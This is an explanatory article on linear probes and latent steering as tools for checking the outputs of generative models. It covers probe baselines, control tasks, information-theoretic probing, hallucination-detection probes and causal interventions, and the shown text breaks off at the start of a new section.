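# Checking the outputs of generative models with linear probes and latent steering

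## What are linear probes and latent edits, and what can they check?

A generative model is a program that produces new text, pictures, music, code or molecules after training on a large collection of existing examples. It turns its input into long lists of numbers, transforms these in stages, and computes the output from the result. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these intermediate numbers that predicts a property, such as whether a generated face will wear glasses. A latent edit is any deliberate change to the numbers before the model computes its output. Researchers use both to study how models work. Both can also help check a claim that comes with an output, such as that a statement is true, that a program does its job, or that a picture shows what the user wanted.

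### Where the latent state sits

The latent state is the internal vector (an ordered list of numbers) from which a model computes its output. Its location depends on the kind of model.

The variational autoencoder, introduced in Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), has the simplest structure. An encoder network compresses an image into a short vector, called the latent state, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from it. Training encourages accurate rebuilding and keeps the vectors close to a bell-shaped distribution, so a vector drawn at random from that distribution also decodes into a plausible image.

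A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two competing networks. A generator turns a random vector into an image, and a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones. The random vector is the latent state, and a GAN has no encoder. In Radford, Metz and Chintala's *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015), the generator turns 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64-pixel image. Vectors of around 512 numbers later became the most common, according to *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024).

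Diffusion models have several candidates for the latent state, because they start from an image of pure noise and remove the noise over many steps. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) describes two. One is the starting noise, which determines the final image as long as the later steps add no randomness. The other is the set of values at the narrowest layer of the denoising network, collected over all the steps.

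The choice of latent state affects how well a probe works. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024) fitted linear probes to several generators of celebrity faces. On a variational autoencoder, the probes for gender and heavy make-up reached 80% accuracy. On a diffusion model, with the fully noised image as the latent state, the probes did poorly. The narrow layer holds more information that a probe can use, but not everything about the image. When Haas and colleagues swapped its values between two images, traits such as gender switched but the backgrounds did not.

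Many image generators combine an autoencoder with diffusion. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which an encoder compresses the training images, the diffusion process runs on the compressed version, and a decoder turns the resulting vector into pixels in a single pass. Anyone who probes such a model has to say which stage they probed.

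Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes one vector per token through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final vector. Researchers call the numbers in these vectors activations, and a transformer's latent state is its activations at one layer. In GPT-2-XL, one of the models in Turner, Thiergart and colleagues' *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), each vector has 1,600 entries. Because every token has a vector at every layer, using a probe requires choosing a layer and a rule for handling the tokens. A common rule is to average the probe's score over all tokens.

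### Reading the latent state with a probe

A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the latent state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe predicts that the property is present.

To find w and b, a researcher runs the model on examples with known labels, stores the latent states and fits w and b to predict the labels from those states. The model itself does not change. For yes-or-no properties, the usual method is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and picks the w and b that make the known labels most probable. For quantities such as solubility, ridge regression minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights. Researchers can also set w without fitting,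 using the mean difference, which is the average latent state of the examples with the property minus the average of those without it.

The penalty matters because latent states have many entries. When there are more entries than examples, some weighted sum of the entries will almost always separate the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe's predictions therefore count as evidence only on examples that were not used to fit it. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it on those examples.

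The standard measure for yes-or-no probes is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two faces with glasses score 2.5 and 3.1, and two without score 1.0 and 2.7. There are four ways to pair a face with glasses and a face without, and the face with glasses scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a probe can reach 1 and still misjudge many examples if its threshold is badly placed.

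When a probe predicts a quantity, R² is the share of the variation in the measured values that the predictions account for. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the average. If the measured values are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 2, the squared errors sum to 1 and the squared deviations sum to 2, so R² is 0.5. Always predicting the average gives an R² of 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on new examples.

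### Changing the latent state

A direction is a vector in the space of latent states that someone takes to stand for a property. Steering is the latent edit that adds a multiple of a direction to the latent state:

h' = h + αv

where v is the direction and α sets the strength.

A toy example with two-number latent states shows how the same direction can serve as both a probe and an edit. Suppose that in some face generator, faces with glasses have the average latent state (3, 1) and faces without glasses have (1, 1). The mean difference is (2, 0), and scaling it to length one gives the direction (1, 0). Used as a probe with b = 0, this direction gives a score equal to the state's first entry. The two averages score 3 and 1, and the natural threshold is halfway between them, at 2. A new face with the state (1.5, 4) scores 1.5, so the probe predicts no glasses. Adding one unit of the direction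 changes the state to (2.5, 4), which scores 2.5, so the probe now predicts glasses.

The probe's reading has flipped, but nobody has checked the picture yet. The edit changes the score to (w·h + b) + α(w·v), so whenever w·v is positive, a large enough α raises the score of any state above any threshold. If the generator's later layers don't use the first entry, the face will come out exactly as before. The new face also has a 4 in the second entry, where both averages have a 1, so it may be quite unlike the faces used to build the probe. Neither the score nor the edit reflects that difference.

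The edit is informative only with a reference measurement, which measures the property on the finished output without using the probe. For glasses, a person can look at the face. The toy case also used the same vector for reading and steering, but in real models the best direction for reading a property is often a poor one for steering it.

### Where the methods came from

Probing and editing developed separately. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors. The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted linear classifiers at many layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it. In ResNet-50, which classifies photographs, the probes' error fell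 at almost every layer, from 99% at the input to 31% near the top.

A layer cannot add information about the photograph. It can only pass on or lose what it received, so the improvement with depth means that the information becomes easier to extract with a weighted sum. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and a page of raw computer code for the same image. Only the picture would be useful to someone in the savannah. A probe can therefore fail even when the information is present. Success doesn't prove that training put the information there, either. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% on the features the layers produced before training, when their weights were still random. Later researchers added baselines and control tasks for reasons like these.

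Latent editing began with arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Radford and colleagues applied this to generated faces. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) reproduces their example, in which the vector for a man with glasses, minus a man without glasses, plus a woman without glasses, gives a woman with glasses. The results were unstable with one face per concept but consistent with the average of three, which is an early argument for the mean difference. In 2016, Larsen and colleagues took averages over images with and without an attribute, and by 2023 Haas and colleagues could make a face smile by adding a direction at the narrow layer of a diffusion model.

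Turner and colleagues brought the idea to language models as "activation addition". They run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", record the activations at one layer, and subtract one set from the other. They then multiply the difference by a coefficient and add it to the model's activations while it processes a new prompt. In one test, they steered GPT-2-XL towards weddings using a direction from the word "weddings" and counted how many of the resulting texts contained wedding-related words. At the best layer, more than 90% did, compared with about 2% without steering. A word count is crude, but it can serve as a reference measurement because it doesn't depend on the direction.

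In the same work, steering the language model OPT away from toxic text lowered its toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of how unnatural the text reads rose from 8.9 to 13.8. This rise is a side effect, meaning a change in outputs or qualities that the edit was not meant to affect. A single pair of prompts also gives little data for estimating a direction. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) instead takes the mean activations over a target dataset and subtracts the mean over a sample of training text.

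### Whose claim is it, and why look inside?

A claim about an output can come from three places, and each calls for its own reference measurement.

| Source of the claim | Example | A possible reference measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | "A bedroom without windows" | People who have not seen the request list what the picture shows |
| The model's own statement | "This function sorts the list" | Unit tests, which run the function on inputs with known answers |
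| The developer's description | "The generator proposes soluble molecules" | Chemistry software estimates solubility for a large random sample |

Somebody who presents a picture as fulfilling a request is making a claim about that picture, and examining the picture is enough to check it. The developer's description covers everything the generator produces, so checking it requires a sample of outputs, and a single insoluble molecule does little to refute it.

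A model's own statement is harder to check because it may be about the model itself. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model that claims not to be thinking about cats. A researcher can compare the model's activations with a direction for cats, but the finished text contains no reference measurement. The blog adds that the direction is only as good as the contexts the researchers took it from, so the probe may miss a second sense of "cat".

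There is little reason to use a probe when a reference measurement is quick and inexpensive. Unit tests, for example, run in seconds and are more informative. Probes are useful mainly when the reference measurement is slow, expensive or unavailable. A laboratory may need days to measure a compound's solubility. Experts cannot read millions of conversations, and using a second language model to read them can double the cost of running the service.

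A probe adds very little computation, since the model has to compute its activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones performed about as well as a prompted language model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini. The strongest probes in the study are more elaborate than a plain weighted sum, and they classify the user's request, so the study is better evidence that probes are inexpensive to run than that they work on finished answers. Probes fitted on short inputs also failed to generalise to long ones, which is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the examples used to fit a probe and those on which it has to work.

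Code security is one example of a property that lacks a good measurement. A reviewer can inspect the whole program, and it can pass every unit test, yet it may still let an attacker in. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) reports a probe for Python functions that scored a vulnerable function above its repaired version in 61 to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The pairs involved types of weakness absent from the probe's training data. The probe did only slightly better than the best method of asking a model directly, and the difference was not always statistically significant. A signal of this strength can help decide which functions a human reviewer should read first, but it can't certify that any function is safe.

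### Three questions for any check

A check that relies on a probe or an edit has to answer three questions:

1. Is the property decodable from the latent state?
2. Does the model use the direction when it computes the output?
3. Does the finished output change as predicted?

A good AUROC on new examples shows that a probe can decode the property, but it leaves the other two questions open. Belinkov explains that this is because researchers train the probe separately from the model, without reference to the model's task. The latent state may therefore carry a property that the later layers never use.

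A model can also use a direction even when editing along it doesn't produce the predicted change. Suppose that adding the direction for glasses makes every face look older and puts glasses on none of them. The model evidently uses that direction, since the picture changed, but the direction does not represent glasses. Age would be a confound here, meaning a feature that accompanies glasses in the data and lets the probe succeed without detecting glasses. Before making an edit, researchers should therefore predict both what will change and what will stay the same.

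An early experiment by Radford and colleagues comes close to this standard. They drew 52 boxes by hand around the windows in 150 generated images of bedrooms, then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a spot lies on a window from the values at a late layer of the generator. The regression gave positive weights to 200 of the layer's feature maps (grids of values that each respond to one kind of pattern). They removed all 200 and generated new images. This is a latent edit but not steering, because it adds no direction. Most of the windows disappeared, and other objects replaced them.

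The pictures are good evidence that the generator used those feature maps to draw windows. But the paper reports neither the regression's accuracy on unseen images nor the number of windows before and after the removal. It also doesn't test removing 200 other feature maps, which might also have removed some windows. Haas and colleagues did make a similar comparison, testing the two strongest directions at the narrow layer of their diffusion model against random directions of the same length. The strongest directions altered recognisable traits such as pose and gender. The random ones barely changed the face at small strengths, and at larger strengths the image quality quickly deteriorated.

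## Does the probe read the property or something that accompanies it?

A high score on new examples shows that a property is decodable, but not how the probe gets its score. The probe may have learned the task itself and use the latent state only to recognise the input. It may also rely on a confound such as length, or on something visible in the finished text, in which case the score is not evidence of what the generator encoded beyond that text.

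### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. They trained probes on latent states from ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. The probes tagged about 97% of words correctly. But the vector also identifies the word, and a probe with enough capacity can memorise that "table" is usually a noun, so its accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

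A control task measures how much a probe can memorise:

1. List every distinct word in the data.
2. Give each word a random tag, drawn with the frequencies of the real tags.
3. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Fit a new probe of the same kind to these labels and measure its accuracy on new sentences.
5. Subtract the result from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

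The word "run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run home". The control task gives the word the same random tag in both, so it might label both as adjectives. A probe can therefore succeed by recognising the word and memorising its tag. ELMo's training could not have put these arbitrary tags into the vectors, so Hewitt and Liang credit any success to the probe. If every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences, and every probe would pass the test.

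A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task of tagging words and 71.2% on a control task with arbitrary tags. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the network was much better at learning arbitrary tags, its 0.1-point advantage on the real task may come from greater capacity. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

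The linear probe's 71.2% is far above guessing, so even a probe that is only a weighted sum can memorise a lot. But low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe has memorised. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that low selectivity leaves open whether the probe used spurious features or the relevant structure.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with tagging without any representation of grammar. They also ran the word vectors through an untrained network. The probe's accuracy on the output was 96.3%, nearly as high as on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

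Different tasks need different controls, because the likely shortcut is not always the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which latent states from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control, with an average AUROC gain of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other.

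### How much information is there to find?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be weak. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowledge of the latent state reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

T is the label and R is the latent state. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, but it is at most the probe's cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower limit on the information about the label in the state, and a better probe brings that limit closer to the true value.

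Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the state encodes the property" and "the probe learned the task" a false dichotomy, since a probe can only learn the task from information that the state contains. So researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex.

They still want a baseline, so they propose a control function, which removes something from the state to measure how much information is lost. Theirs replaces each word's contextual vector with a fixed vector for that word. For English tags, the initial uncertainty is 3.61 bits. A probe on the language model BERT leaves 0.23 bits, and a probe on the fixed vectors leaves 0.39. BERT's use of context therefore adds 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. In six of the eleven languages tested, the estimated gain was below zero. The true gain can't be negative, so these results show how much imperfect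 probes can distort the estimate.

Alain and Bengio's point that a layer can't add information about a photograph also applies to text. If no two sentences produce identical states, the layers don't lose information either, so the states hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Similarly, the states that a fixed model computes from a question and a generated answer can't hold more information about whether the answer is right than the full text of both does.

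The states can make a property easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept ease of extraction as a reason to use simple probes, though they don't try to measure it. For checking outputs, it is a good reason to stay with linear probes. If a weighted sum can find the property, the model has probably done much of the computation already, whereas a large probe may have done that computation itself.

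Pimentel and colleagues also argue that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity misleads. Its probe, which works by prompting a language model, scored 74.48% on a control task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

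### Counting the effort

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how easily labels can be extracted from latent states. Suppose Alice has the latent states and their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the labels well lets her send a shorter message. But Bob needs the probe too, so the total length includes both the labels and the probe.

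In the simplest version, Alice sends the first block of labels in full, and she and the receiver both fit the same probe to it, so she never sends the probe. She uses the probe to compress the next block, then both refit it to all the labels sent so far. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels, and the first 10 take 10 bits. If the probe then gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for each of the other 90, each takes −log₂(0.9), or about 0.15 bits, and the total is about 24 bits. If the states are unrelated to the labels, the probabilities stay near 0.5 and the total stays near 100 bits.

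The method distinguishes real tags from random ones when accuracy does not. A neural-network probe on ELMo's lowest layer, which contains context-free word vectors, scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random tags of a control task. The random tags therefore look better represented if judged by accuracy. But they needed a longer message, 267 kilobits compared with 163 for the real tags, because they required a larger probe. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings at this layer, and message length ranked the two tasks correctly in all ten, while accuracy ranked them wrongly in eight.

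A simple way to apply this to an output check is to fit the probe on increasing numbers of labelled examples and see how quickly it improves. A probe that needs many thousands of examples may be building the property out of other features. But fast learning doesn't rule out confounds. Output length, for example, is easy to read from a latent state, so a probe that relies on it would learn quickly and encode the labels in a short message.

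### Baselines for a check

Ruling out confounds requires comparisons aimed at particular shortcuts.

| Baseline | What to do | Rival explanation that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, with the labels in random order | Luck, or trying many layers and keeping the best |
| Random directions | Score the examples along random directions | The two groups differ so much that almost any direction separates them |
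| Surface features | Fit a classifier on length, word counts or formatting | A confound that is visible in the output |
| Output confidence | Rank answers by the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens | A signal that is available without a probe |
| Separate groups | Keep each template, topic or question on one side of the split between fitting and testing | The probe recognises the template or topic |
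| Untrained network | Fit the same probe on a network with random weights | Any network would pass this information on from its input |
| Another model | Fit the same probe on a different model that reads the same text | Any capable reader could find the property in the text |

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compares probes on latent states with a classifier that uses ten features of the visible answer. When the model generated its own answers, the setting of earlier claims about hidden knowledge, the classifier matched or beat the probes. The paper also found that rough automatic rules for labelling answers as correct can create a false probe signal, which can persist in tests on other data.

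The same work includes a task in which the proposed answer alone doesn't show whether it is correct. The model reads about an ant's moves on a grid and judges a proposed final position. The wrong positions are the true endpoints of other paths, so a classifier that sees only the proposed position scores 0.500, which is chance. On short paths the probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the verdict in the model's output. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing out the steps, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54. The short-path result is decent evidence that the model's internal states can hold more than its output reveals, because the probe couldn't have succeeded from the proposed position alone.

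Difficulty is another confound when the property is correctness. A probe can learn which questions are hard without detecting anything about a particular answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether latent states predict a correct answer before the model gives it. Long solutions and low-confidence solutions fail more often, so the baseline includes length and confidence. Once the baseline also included difficulty, latent states from early in the reasoning added little to comparisons across questions. They could still help distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, where difficulty is constant. The study tests each probe only on questions it was not trained on.

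Testing a probe on a separate group of examples can help show whether it reads the property or something that accompanies it. Some truth probes fail on negated sentences, which suggests that they learned something about the form of the original sentences. Probes for molecular properties can similarly rely on simple features of the sequence, so researchers have to control for those features before concluding that a probe detects the chemical property itself.

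### Private knowledge or public text?

A probe can pass most of these tests and still detect only what any careful reader could. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) show this by leaving out the generator. They study systems that retrieve passages relevant to a question and have a language model write a response from them. The model sometimes hallucinates, adding content that the passages don't support. In the RAGTruth dataset, human annotators marked any unsupported parts in nearly 18,000 such responses from six generators.

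A separate language model, the observer, processes the passages, the question and the response without generating any text. The researchers average its latent states at a middle layer over the response tokens, reduce the average to 512 numbers, and apply logistic regression. These steps combine into one weighted sum, so the result is an ordinary linear probe.

The researchers fitted the probe on 15,090 responses and tested it on 2,700 others, 34.9% of which contained hallucinations. They tried four observers with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, and size made little difference: the AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894. Asking the observers directly whether the response contained unsupported content worked much worse, with AUROCs from 0.418 to 0.728. But they used only one prompt and did not tune it, so better prompting might narrow the gap.

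Several checks address the shortcuts described above:

- **Memorisation.** Without the reduction to 512 numbers, the probe on the largest observer scored 0.9995 on its training data and 0.801 on the test data. The reduction cut the gap between training and test scores to between 0.009 and 0.013 across the observers. A well-chosen penalty on large weights worked about as well.
- **Length.** Ranking responses by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664. When the researchers compared only responses of similar length, the best probe fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its success.
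- **Familiar generators.** The researchers refitted the probe without one generator at a time, and in one version also kept the test prompts out of training. They estimate that a new generator would cost at most about 0.02 AUROC.
- **Mixed generators.** The share of hallucinated responses ranges from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, so a probe can gain by telling generators apart. When the researchers scored each generator separately and averaged the results, the AUROC was 0.857 instead of 0.894.

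The observer has no access to the generator's latent states, so a high detection score alone can't show that a probe reads the generator's private knowledge. Earlier methods that use the generator's internal states had reported AUROCs between 0.803 and 0.857 on RAGTruth, but on different subsets, so the results can't be ranked directly. Rathmayr and colleagues did not fit their probe to a generator's own states, so their results don't show how much that access would improve detection. Their task also favours an outside reader, because the observer sees the passages as well as the response. An observer has less evidence to use when the generator recalls a fact from memory.

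The probe's scores are less useful for making decisions than its AUROC suggests. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that contain hallucinations with the share of hallucinated responses that the probe flags. At a probability threshold of 0.5, the best probe had an F1 of 0.763 on the full test set. On the two generators that hallucinate in about 10% of their responses, F1 fell to 0.404–0.405.

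Part of this fall comes from hallucinated responses being rarer, which lowers F1 even when the probe distinguishes them from sound ones equally well. Suppose a probe flags 80% of hallucinated responses and 20% of sound ones. If half of 450 responses are hallucinated, it flags 180 of them correctly and raises 45 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. If only 42 are hallucinated, as for GPT-4 in this test set, it flags about 34 correctly and raises about 82 false alarms, and F1 drops to 0.43.

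Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, also gets worse when conditions change. The average mismatch was 0.073 to 0.088 on the full test set but reached 0.121 on individual task types. Anyone who uses such a probe where hallucinations are rare has to set a new threshold using examples from that setting.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with the generator's own states, but they tested a different property, whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read the model's own latent state at the end of the question, and others read the states of different models given the same question. On the full test sets, the model's own states gave no clear advantage.

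The researchers suspected that agreement between models hid a real difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs of another's. They kept the probes unchanged but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own states now gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but no advantage in mathematics.

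This is better evidence of private knowledge than a high AUROC, because it measures what the model's own states add. But the advantage is small, and the probes' AUROCs were much lower on these disputed questions than on the full test sets.

### What can a signal in the first layer mean?

The layer at which a probe first succeeds can also suggest what it reads. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for text quality in 11 languages. They took texts written or translated by people and made worse versions by machine-translating each one into English, then Chinese, then back into English and finally into its original language. They then used a logistic regression on the average latent state of each text to tell the two versions apart.

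In all four language models, probes at the first layer were clearly more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy peaked at roughly 75 to 77% in the middle to late layers. The two versions of a text have nearly the same content, so topic is unlikely to explain this accuracy. The researchers take this as support for the idea that the models may encode quality as a direction.

A simpler explanation is that the probe reads word choice. The first layer can do little to combine words into larger meanings, and an average over all tokens is close to a summary of which words the text contains. Machine translation may favour common words or leave typical errors, and a probe could detect either without any representation of how well the text reads. Word identity alone can be enough for high accuracy. In Voita and Titov's results, the lowest layer of ELMo, which uses no context, was enough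 to tag 93.7% of words correctly. The rise in accuracy at later layers suggests that context adds information, but that information could also be specific to machine translation.

The comparison text is also a problem because one of the two datasets, FLORES, consists of professional translations. Much of the probe's task is therefore to separate human translation from repeated machine translation, and a direction that does this may not separate good original writing from bad.

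Cegin and colleagues also steered the models with the corresponding mean difference and trained small classifiers on the generated texts. When they chose the steering strength separately for each case and put no examples in the prompt, steering at an early layer improved the classifiers in 97.73% of cases. This suggests that the direction is useful, but steering with a direction for the language itself also helped in 86.36% of cases. In the Llama models, the quality and language directions were almost parallel for Amharic, Hebrew and Maltese, and almost exactly opposite for the other languages. Because the two directions lie on nearly the same line, they are hard to interpret as separate properties. A classifier on word counts would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from vocabulary, and ratings by native speakers would show whether its scores track quality among texts that were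 not machine-translated.

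## Does the model use the direction that the probe found?

A probe can pass every baseline in the previous section and still read information that the later layers do not use. To test for this, researchers change the latent state along the probe's direction, run the rest of the model, and examine the output. They can add the direction, remove it, or replace the state's component along it with the component from another input.

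### Adding, removing and exchanging

Take a direction v scaled to length one, and let p = v·h be the component of the latent state h along it.

| Test | Edited state | What success shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | h + αv | Sufficiency: a push along v is enough to produce the property | Whether the model normally produces the property this way |
| Removing | h − pv | Necessity: the property in the output depends on this component | Whether the edit removed something else too |
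| Interchange | h + (p′ − p)v, where p′ comes from another input | The output follows the value of this component | Whether the edited state resembles any real one |

In the toy face generator from the first section, faces with glasses had an average state of (3, 1), faces without had an average of (1, 1), and the direction was (1, 0). Adding two units of the direction to the average face with glasses gives (5, 1), and removing the direction gives (0, 1). An interchange with the average face without glasses gives (1, 1), an ordinary state for this generator. The other two results lie outside the range between the averages, so the generator may respond to them unusually.

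Steering tests only whether a direction is sufficient to change the output. A large enough push along it may change the output of a model that never relies on that direction. Removing the direction may leave the output unchanged even when the model does use it, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere, or a backup component that is normally inactive may take over.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain interchange with two landmarks. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores part of its latent state, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored part in place of the original. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part matters for recalling where a landmark is. Each pair of inputs has a predicted answer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov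 et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, call the share of correct predictions the interchange intervention accuracy.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used removal to ask which grammatical properties BERT needs when it predicts words. Removing one direction is rarely enough, since a new probe can often find the property along another. They therefore repeated the removal:

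1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses from every latent state.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until it does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the reduced states to BERT's word-prediction layer and count the correct words.

Removing any direction can lower the model's accuracy, so one control removes the same number of random directions. Another control supplies the correct labels for the removed property as an extra input and retrains the layer that follows. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

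BERT's original accuracy was about 94% in this experiment, in which it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
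| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The clearest evidence that BERT uses a property is for coarse part of speech. Removing it harmed BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did, and giving the labels back raised accuracy to 97.3%. Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that is decodable but unused. The probes did well compared with the score of about 59% from always guessing the most common label, yet BERT's predictions improved slightly when the information was removed. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the information may only be needed in earlier layers.

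The fall to 7.1% for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence of use than it seems. BERT's latent state has 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves very little information, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. With the words hidden, as in BERT's training, both kinds of removal left an accuracy of 4.67%. Under the experiment's own rule, equal damage from random directions means there is no evidence of use. In the same setting, there was still evidence that BERT uses the coarse part of speech, because removing it cut accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while the random control cut it only to 54.6%.

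Probe accuracy did not predict the damage across the six properties, although six are too few to rule out a relationship. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can find, so any layers after the edit might still recover the property by a nonlinear computation.

### When the probe grades its own edit

If researchers measure an intervention's effect with the probe that supplied the direction, they learn little about the model's output. In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, Wang and Gao (2026) studied models that answer questions about videos. They generated scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, and looked for directions that represent each object's position. They write in the abstract that these directions causally control the model's "spatial outputs".

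The appendix describes the experiment behind this claim. Wang and Gao fitted a linear probe at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to predict an object's three coordinates. They used its weights to compute the direction that raises the probe's x-coordinate reading without changing the other two. They added this direction to the object's tokens at layer 12, ran the model again, and recorded the same probe's reading.

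Adding 0.30 units moved the reading by 0.091 on average, and subtracting 0.30 moved it by −0.102. The sign of the change was right in 54 of 60 trials. The comparison direction had the same length, but its product with the probe's weights is zero, so the probe cannot register it. With that direction, the sign was right in 29 of 60 trials, which is about chance.

This contrast follows largely from how they chose the two directions. As the first section showed, adding αv changes a probe's score by α(w·v), whatever the model does afterwards. The reading moved by only about a third of the expected amount, presumably because layer 12 processed the edited state before the probe read it. That is some evidence that the edit persists through a layer of computation, but it doesn't show that the model's answers depend on the edit.

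Wang and Gao could have tested whether an edit changes the model's answers, since their dataset contains questions such as whether the yellow cylinder is to the left of the red one. An edit that moves the yellow cylinder to the other side of the red one should reverse the answer. Elsewhere in the paper, they changed the scenes themselves and measured the effect on answers. Shuffling the objects' colours changed 41.0% of the answers about which object is closer, and shuffling their positions changed 48.6%. Colour should not matter to these questions, so the model's answers probably don't depend on position alone.

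They also fine-tuned the model to keep nearby objects close together in its latent states. Its accuracy on a benchmark of spatial questions was then 35.6%, compared with 29.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that shaping the representation is useful, but the training changed the model's weights, so the result can't show which directions the original model used.

### When the edit creates a state that never occurs

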